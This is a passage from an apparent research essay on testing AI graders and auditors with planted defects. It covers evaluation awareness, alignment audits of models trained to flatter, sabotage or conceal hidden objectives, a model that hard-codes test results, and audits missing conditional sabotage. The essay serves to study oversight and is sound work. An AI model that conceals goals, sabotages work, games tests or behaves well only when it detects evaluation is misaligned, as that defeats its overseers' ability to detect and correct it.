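The evidence on ranking is mixed. In *RealMath-Eval*, the four graders ranked the same on model-written solutions as on student solutions, except that the top two swapped places. The fact-listing prompt for clinical notes kept its lead on commercial notes. The step-checking grader lost its large lead on the support desk, but the two graders in that comparison saw different information. The version of CriticGPT without search could fall behind ChatGPT, but CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted errors. So a large lead on planted errors, but not a small one, is reasonable evidence of a lead on natural errors when the graders see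 the same input and neither was built around the test. Results on software mutants are consistent with this.

Seeded defects are weakest as a way to estimate an evaluator's sensitivity to natural errors. Such an estimate can be off by 40 percentage points even within one defect family, as in the support desk case. A fixed correction factor doesn't look promising either, because the ratio between the two error rates in *RealMath-Eval* varied from 1.1 to 2.2 among graders doing the same task.

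Estimating a grader's sensitivity to natural errors directly requires people to check outputs that the grader passed. Suppose a grader flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers confirm errors in 300 of them. The reviewers then check a random 400 of the 9,500 passed outputs and find errors in 8, or 2%. This suggests that the grader missed about 190 errors, so its sensitivity is 300/490, or 61%. The 95% interval for the 2% runs from 1.0% to 3.9%, so the sensitivity could be from 45% to 76%. This method takes 900 careful reviews, and any error that the reviewers also miss makes the grader look better than it is. But the estimate is based on errors that the system actually made, in their natural proportions.

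## Graders that recognise the test items or were tuned on them

A test with realistic, correctly labelled planted errors can still give a misleading estimate of how well a grader does on ordinary work. The grader may recognise the items as tests. The items, or others from the same defect families, may have influenced the grader through its training data or prompt. Defects may also be so much more common in the test than in use that the developer picks a grader that works well only on the test.

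A high share of defects in a test can lead a developer to choose the prompt that is less accurate on real work. Suppose one prompt gives a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and another gives 80% and 2%. If three-quarters of the test items are defective, as in Mohammadi's test, the grader reaches the right verdict on 91% of items with the first prompt and 85% with the second. If only 2% of real work is faulty, the figures are 80% and 98%. A developer who went by the test's overall accuracy would pick the first prompt, which flags a fifth of correct work. Weighting the two rates by the expected share of errors corrects this, as it does for precision, but no formula corrects for recognition or tuning.

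### Telling planted items from real ones

McAleese and colleagues checked whether the bugs that OpenAI's contractors had planted were easy to recognise. They trained language models, called discriminators, to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Small models did poorly and performance improved smoothly with model size, which is good evidence that the planted bugs had no trivial giveaway.

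The improvement with size is harder to interpret, because a larger model may detect fainter traces of editing or may be better at analysing code and finding the bug. The training data also included much other good and bad code, which rewards finding bugs. But the critics did not depend on whatever the discriminators had learned. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

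A cleaner check compares planted errors with natural ones, so that both groups contain errors, and uses a classifier limited to surface features. The classifier might count words and punctuation, for example, but could not calculate the flow in a channel. If it can separate the two groups on items it was not trained on, the planted errors have a surface cue, and the grader may be using the same cue.

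On Mohammadi's support desk, this classifier would easily pick out the planted early stops, because they all send the customer the same message. That would not prove that the grader uses the message as a cue, because a classifier trained on many runs can learn that a sentence recurs, while a grader given one run at a time cannot. The tester can check whether the grader catches the most recognisable planted errors more often than the others. A stronger test is to put the suspected cue into correct items and see whether false alarms increase.

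### Models that can tell a test from real use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from evaluations or from real use. They measured the chance that a model rates a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

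These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues did not study whether models make this judgement unprompted or act on it, and their records were of models working on tasks, not of planted defects to be graded. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the records as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, and more than 89% when asked about its origin.

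When six models judged real-use records that the same six had generated, the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the records seemed. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with the judging model left this share between 8% and 11%. A defect that one model writes into another model's work may leave a similar trace of the writer.

Graders also respond to context outside the item. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores, for example that models with low scores would be shut down. The graders were usually more lenient when the sentence was included. The detailed results work out to an average fall in the share of responses labelled unsafe of 2.7 percentage points on one safety benchmark and 0.5 on another,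 less than the roughly 3 points in the paper's summary. The largest single drop was from 33.1% to 23.3%, on subtly harmful responses.

The result from Gupta and colleagues is a reason to give the grader exactly the same instructions in the test as in use. It is not evidence that graders recognise planted items, because the graders were told about the stakes but not that they were taking a test. The material shown alongside each item should also match what the grader sees in use. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), graders changed their verdicts on an identical answer when they could also see what other agents had told the agent that wrote it.

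A grader's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it suspects a test. One of the three models in the leniency study writes out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. Conversely, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), ordinary reasoning about the quality of a supplied answer, which graders do all the time, can look like a suspicion of being tested.

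### Threat images in airport baggage

Airport screeners, like the radar operators of SAGE, look for things that almost never appear, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with that of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener notices the threat and gives feedback. At many European airports, screeners whose detection rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

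Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one airport. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

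Screeners at this airport detected 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would detect, but it is unknown by how much, because the study measured how realistic the images looked and not how much recognising a fake helps. The detection rate is more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better in a certification test.

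Projected threats looked most natural in cluttered bags, where there are more ways to fit an object in. In a grader test, a planted error may likewise fit better into a long, detailed item than into a short one, where any edit stands out.

### Blind cases in forensic laboratories

Forensic analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which laboratories received some declared test samples and some disguised as routine work. The laboratories had more misses and more false positives on the disguised samples.

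Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has sent mock cases through its normal workflow. A quality team separate from the analysts invents a suspect, obtains a real police case number, packs the evidence as an officer would and delivers it to the police property room. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. Analysts recognised some because the handwriting on the form was too neat. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another analyst found fingerprints on parts of a crowbar where nobody would hold it.

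An analyst who spots a mock case gets a gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays a dollar. Analysts must explain their guesses, and the quality team uses the explanations to disguise mock cases better, for example by writing with the hand they don't normally use. Hundl and colleagues also report that every unexpected result came from how the team had prepared the case. In one case, the team had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs.

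Blind cases can also reveal behaviour that declared tests rarely bring out. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 mock cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite correct answer, or 43%. (The paper's figure of 40.3% also counts 29 items that were unfit for comparison.) The laboratory accepts such answers when the evidence is poor, and it had made some cases hard on purpose. In declared tests, the expected answer is typically definite. If a grader may answer "unsure", the tester should count those answers separately, because a grader can avoid errors by declining to decide.

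A tester can copy the gift-card scheme with little effort by asking the grader, in a separate call, which items look planted and why. The answers show which signs of planting the model can detect, but not whether it uses them when grading.

### Gold questions for crowd workers

Companies that pay crowd workers to label data mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know, to measure each worker's accuracy. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) includes a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so 20 for 400 labels. If the pool is small, the questions repeat and workers flag them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that workers can also collude. Companies can enlarge the pool by altering data that people have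 already labelled to make new gold questions, with manual audits to decide which alterations to use. This is much like planting defects with mutation operators.

### Graders without memory

Many of these problems arise because people remember earlier items. A grader that runs on a fixed model and receives each item in a separate call has no memory of them. It cannot detect that a question has come up before, exchange information with other graders or become less thorough because defects are rare. It could still respond to a clue within a single item, like the neat handwriting in Houston. But it could not use the consecutive case numbers that gave away several other mock cases there, which stand out only when the cases are seen together.

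Some set-ups still let a grader remember test items. A grader that receives twenty items in one prompt can detect that most of them are defective or that several share a sentence. If the company that runs the model trains its next version on past inputs, the whole test may be in that version's training data.

A grader may also have been trained on the clean parents. Xi and colleagues planted errors in papers from a 2025 conference, and the training data of a later model may include the originals. Such a model could flag a passage because it differs from the published version, without following the argument, but it could not do so with new work. A tester can check for this effect by comparing the grader's sensitivity on parents written before and after its training data ends.

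A developer can tune a grader to the test items even when the model has no memory of them. After each test, the developer can see which defects the grader missed and revise the prompt to catch them.

### How prompt revision raises a score

Revisions that don't improve a grader can still raise its score if the developer keeps the best one. Suppose a grader catches 70% of defects, and a developer tries ten versions of its prompt on the same 20 planted defects. None of the versions changes the true sensitivity, but some score higher by chance. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will catch 17 of the 20 on average, so the developer will report a sensitivity of about 85%. On new defects, the chosen version will still catch 70%. With 200 planted defects, the best version would score about 75%. The inflation is smaller in practice, because versions of one prompt tend to miss the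 same defects.

Revisions aimed at specific misses can raise the score much further. Mohammadi's step-checking grader missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, which used only four fixed sentences. A developer who read the misses could add those four sentences to the prompt as examples of forbidden promises. If the grader then caught all 50, its overall score would rise from 86% to 99%, but it might be no better at spotting a fifth promise in different words. Telling the grader to check every promise against the shop's policy might produce the same score and also help it catch promises with new wording. The developer can't tell the two revisions apart using the original set, and so needs to test them on promises that weren't used to write the prompt.

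### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Protects against | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the set secret | Items entering training data | Outsiders cannot check the labels |
| Rotating sets | Leaks and gradual tuning | Every new set needs validity checks |
| Fresh items from the same operators | Memorised items | Cheap, but no help if the grader was tuned to the defect family |
| Planting items in live traffic | Cues from the test setting | Staff, and safeguards against real consequences |
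| Separate sets for tuning and qualification | Scores inflated by prompt revision | More items, and the qualification set wears out with use |

Test items are hard to keep secret when the grader runs on another company's computers, because the tester has to send them to that company. Secrecy also rules out outside audits that could find errors in the answer key.

Rotation makes scores hard to compare over time. If a grader scores 90% on one set of 300 defects and 85% on the next, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 10 points. The drop could be due to chance, a harder set or a change in the grader. Running the same version of the grader on both sets rules out a change in the grader, so the tester has to keep the old set and the old version.

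Planting items in live traffic tests the whole system under its usual conditions, but the planted items must not cause harm. The Houston team limits its mock fingerprint cases to property and other nonviolent crimes so that the prints stay out of state and federal databases. On a support desk, a planted run must not trigger a real refund. The Houston team aims for mock cases equal to 5% of the monthly caseload, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Supplies for the blood tests alone cost about $29,000 in 2018.

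Planting defects at a realistic rate also means that results arrive slowly. If a support desk handles 1,000 runs a day and the tester plants defects in 1% of them, collecting 300 results takes a month. The tester can plant more if the grader judges each run separately, because the rate then doesn't affect its verdicts. A low rate matters more when people review the flags, since frequent planted errors would take up their time and change what they expect to find.

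Once a developer uses the misses on a qualification set to revise the grader, for example by changing its prompt, the set becomes another tuning set, and the next version of the grader needs a new qualification set. The new set should also include families of defects that were withheld from tuning. McAleese and colleagues used the catch rate on planted bugs as their main measure for most of the CriticGPT project, but a second set, made up of bugs that people had caught, exposed the kinds of error that the critic had learned not to report.

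## Planted behaviours in whole models and defects too hard to plant

Some graders examine a whole model instead of one piece of its work. In an *alignment audit*, people or auditing agents question a model, give it tasks and sometimes inspect its internal computations, looking for goals or habits that its developers did not intend. These may show only in certain conversations, so a single answer makes a poor test item. Testers train a behaviour into a model and use the whole model as the known-answer item.

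### Training a behaviour in

Earlier studies had made only a handful of such models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and took three steps:

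1. They trained it on one of two kinds of text. The first was 3,000 chats in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. The second was 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in an assistant called PRISM-4.
2. They trained it not to admit the behaviour. They collected prompts that had drawn out admissions, had another model rewrite the replies to reveal nothing, and trained on the new replies. A stricter version also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid.
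3. They told the finished model that it was PRISM-4, without mentioning the behaviour, and gave it 50 situations designed to bring the behaviour out. A language-model grader scored each response from 0 to 10, and 5 or more counted as showing the behaviour.

The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two kinds of text and two kinds of training against admitting the behaviour. Each model showed its behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama did.

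The third step is necessary because training can leave a model's behaviour unchanged, producing something like an equivalent mutant, whereas deleting the eligibility check always removes it from a refund run. The confirmation depends on another language-model grader, but its task is easier than an auditor's because it is told which behaviour to look for.

In the test, an auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with the model and then lists ten guesses. The audit succeeds if a grader decides that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. This rule is generous because the agent knows there is something to find, and ten guesses can match by accident, as a long list of complaints can. A tester could measure how often accidental matches occur by scoring the same ten guesses against the 13 behaviours that the model was not trained to have.

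The test also includes no models without a planted behaviour, so it cannot measure a false-alarm rate. Llama had its own quirks, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove, and an agent gets no credit for reporting one of them.

### How success depends on the training method

The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. With nothing but ordinary chat, it found the behaviour about a third of the time:

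| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model has to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model after an internal adjustment towards honesty | 22.3% |

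The three best tools used a varied batch of inputs written by a second model. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat.

The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and given the milder training against admissions. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models trained on chats and given the stricter training. With raw text, it succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the first group. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the second group, and nine of the twelve did worse.

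A likely reason is that the best tools recover the training material. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it has to continue a document. Similarly, when the agent had one of the models that favour Anthropic write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked there. These cues come from the planting, like the repeated message in Mohammadi's early stops. A habit picked up by accident would probably have no documents describing it, so the 58% may be a poor guide to the chance of finding one. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of trained model, because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

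The average also combines very different success rates for different behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Each tool's figure is based on 896 attempts, but the sample size for predicting success on a new behaviour is 14, the number of behaviours tested. Twelve of the 56 models were also used to develop the tools.

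Some failures came after the agent already had the evidence. Petri's reports on one model described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents took it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. A tool that picks out recognisable features in a model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles.

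### Saboteurs among harmless models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, and used two harmless versions for comparison. To make the training data, they instructed a model to sabotage tasks from Anthropic's internal usage, then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the record. One saboteur also learned from documents that describe the sabotage and a motive for it. The researchers did not train any of the saboteurs to conceal what it was doing.

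To confirm the behaviour, Treutlein and colleagues had a grader check responses to new tasks in two ways. When it looked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, it also flagged some responses from the harmless models. When it looked for clear signs, such as destruction that no mistake could explain, it flagged only the saboteurs.

An auditing agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. Someone guessing at random would do this one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew that there were three saboteurs. Bowman also found examples of open sabotage by each saboteur, which makes his result more convincing than those odds alone.

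On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but unrelated misbehaviour in many other conversations obscured it in the overall report and average scores. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial Sonnet 4.5. All three saboteurs would have stood out from that model on their scores alone, so the agent's sensitivity was one in three or three in three, depending on which model served as the clean one.

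### Anthropic's tests of its own audits

In March 2025, Anthropic published a study in which human teams audited a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective.

A game like this can't be repeated with the same people, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, replaced the people with three kinds of agent. The first, an investigator, found the same model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the figure to 42%. Both figures come from one model, which Anthropic had also used to develop the agent, so they are weak evidence of how well it would find other hidden objectives.

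The second agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third searches broadly for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours but left people with many conversations to review.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for the model Claude Mythos Preview, sets these exercises beside later ones:

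| Exercise | Models with a planted behaviour | How Anthropic planted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 1 | Training, including training to conceal | Found by three of four human teams |
| Broad search by an agent | 10 | Instructions to the model, without training | 7 found |
| Realistic variants of normal training | 4 | Training | All 4 rated worse than their comparison models |
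| Open sabotage | 3 | Training | All 3 found by a person with an agent |
| Sabotage under particular conditions | 1 | Training | Missed |

Anthropic says that auditing succeeded in every exercise before the last, but it is counting exercises rather than models, since the broad search missed three behaviours. One of those, a passive form of underperformance on research that could be mistaken for ordinary weakness, is relevant to the risks the report assesses. A single catch rate across the rows would be meaningless because the exercises differ in who searched, what they knew and how hard the behaviour was to find. The first model is the only one in which Anthropic worked extensively to hide the behaviour.

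The model that the audit missed put flaws into code only in circumstances that the audit did not reproduce, and it was not otherwise trained to hide this behaviour. The audit conversations therefore didn't contain the harmful behaviour, just as the reply to a customer doesn't show that an eligibility check was skipped. Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its view that audits may not detect behaviours that occur rarely or never under audit conditions.

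The comparison models caused difficulty here too. In the third exercise, a brief manual review found that all four trained models showed deception that would have triggered a major investigation. But it also found worrying behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models.

Natural misbehaviour provides a separate check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR disagreed mainly about the audit's sensitivity. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that the audit had missed, and inferred that there might be more. It also expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. It recommended keeping some audit techniques out of all development work, the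 same precaution as withholding whole defect families.

Anthropic reported a more serious miss after cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, writing that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### Errors beyond the maker's ability

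People and models can plant only defects that they can think of and verify. If a share u of natural errors lies beyond them, then

sensitivity to natural errors = (1 − u) × S + u × H

where S is the grader's sensitivity to errors within the makers' reach and H its sensitivity to the rest. Suppose the planted errors are a perfect substitute for the natural ones within reach, and S is 95%. If u is 20%, the sensitivity to all natural errors can be anything from 76% to 96%, because the test provides no information about H. The makers can't measure u either, since they would have to recognise the errors in order to count them. A more capable maker can reduce u, and GPT-5's planted errors in papers were indeed harder to find than Gemini's, but u will rise again if the systems under evaluation improve faster than their checkers.

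*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows on a small scale how a grader's limits can shape its verdicts. One task was to write a function that merges intervals if they overlap or touch. It should merge (1, 2) and (2, 3), but not (1, 2) and (3, 4), which have a gap between them. In each of twelve rounds, a model wrote eight solutions and a program kept the two with the highest scores as the basis for the next eight. Half of each score came from a few visible tests and half from a grader. Hidden tests, which did not affect selection, measured whether the solutions were right.

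With Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, 90 of 96 solutions in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The winning solution merged (1, 2) with (3, 4). The grader quoted the faulty line, correctly described what it does, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, only 4 of 96 solutions scored that high but failed the hidden tests. When Gozel then asked each grader to solve the task itself three times, Opus succeeded once and Haiku all three times.

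Each model made only three attempts. If the two models were equally good at the task and got four of the six attempts right between them, Haiku would get all three of its attempts right one time in five. The difference in accepted solutions is much larger, but Haiku's figure comes from a single run, and the solutions within a run are not independent. The study covers only four small tasks and one family of graders. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

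Gozel also tested a defence called commit-first judging, in which the grader solves the task before it sees any solution and then compares each solution with its own. On the interval task, this eliminated the false acceptances in both runs. On a second task, reading durations from text, it increased them from 37 and 41 of 96 to 50 and 75. The grader's own solution to that task wrongly accepted badly formed text, and neither model solved the task in any of its three attempts.

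Gozel concludes that a few trial attempts can show in advance where the defence is safe. The interval task fits this conclusion less well than the paper suggests. If Opus's true success rate on the task were only one in three, it would be right in both runs only one time in nine, so the defence may have succeeded by luck.

A maker of known-answer items runs the same risk as a grader that commits to an answer first. If Opus had certified solutions to the interval task while mistaken about what counts as touching, it would have labelled the faulty ones "correct" and the sound ones "defective". A grader with the same misconception would then have got full marks. Such wrong labels will be most common on the hardest items, where the tester most needs reliable ones.

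### Ways to plant harder defects

Putting an error into correct work can be easier than noticing it. Someone who knows nothing about hydraulics can change the exponent in Manning's equation from 2/3 to 3/4, but a grader has to know or derive the formula to catch the change. The same is true of behaviours planted in whole models. Training on a few thousand chats was enough to plant behaviours that an agent then found in only 22% of attempts.

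The person planting a defect still needs a correct original, and for work at the limit of what anyone can do, there may be no verified one. They must also know that the change did damage. If someone changes "less than" to "at most" in a long proof they don't understand, the proof may fail or may still hold.

For some work, a program can check whether a planted change did damage. Someone planting a defect in a Lean proof can alter one step and run the checker, without understanding the mathematics. Similarly, the hidden tests in Gozel's study caught the fault that Opus had praised. Gozel had checked those tests on 16 deliberately broken solutions, and they caught 15.

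A rejection by Lean shows only that the proof is not valid as written. The theorem may still be true, and a mathematician might fill the gap in a minute, so someone has to decide whether a prose version with the same gap is defective. The item's maker needs a counterexample or a disproof to certify that a claim is false. Research plans and policy advice have no checker like Lean. Where such a checker exists, a developer can often use it instead of the grader, so results on checkable work are mainly of interest as a guide to uncheckable work, where errors may be of a different kind.

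A tester can also use a weaker grader as a proxy for today's best grader judging a stronger system. People can't reliably plant errors that are beyond both their own ability and the best grader's, but they can plant and certify errors that are beyond a small model's. If the small model still catches most errors in work it could not have produced, the best grader may do so too when it judges a more capable system. Repeating the test with graders of different sizes would show how quickly sensitivity falls as the gap between grader and system widens.

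Most existing exercises are not designed this way. In its earlier exercises, Anthropic planted behaviours in models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. All of these are less capable than Mythos Preview, the model whose audit the exercises are meant to support. Anthropic has limited confidence that what it learned from training the four Sonnet 4 variants applies to Mythos Preview.

Using a stand-in also assumes that ability is a single scale, on which a tester can measure how far a grader is below a system. In Gozel's study, the smaller model was the better grader on the interval task, so a tester who used it as the weak stand-in would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger one. A small model may also fail for reasons that don't affect a large one, such as losing track of a long text. A stronger system may go wrong in ways that weaker ones can't, such as by behaving well only when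 it recognises a test.
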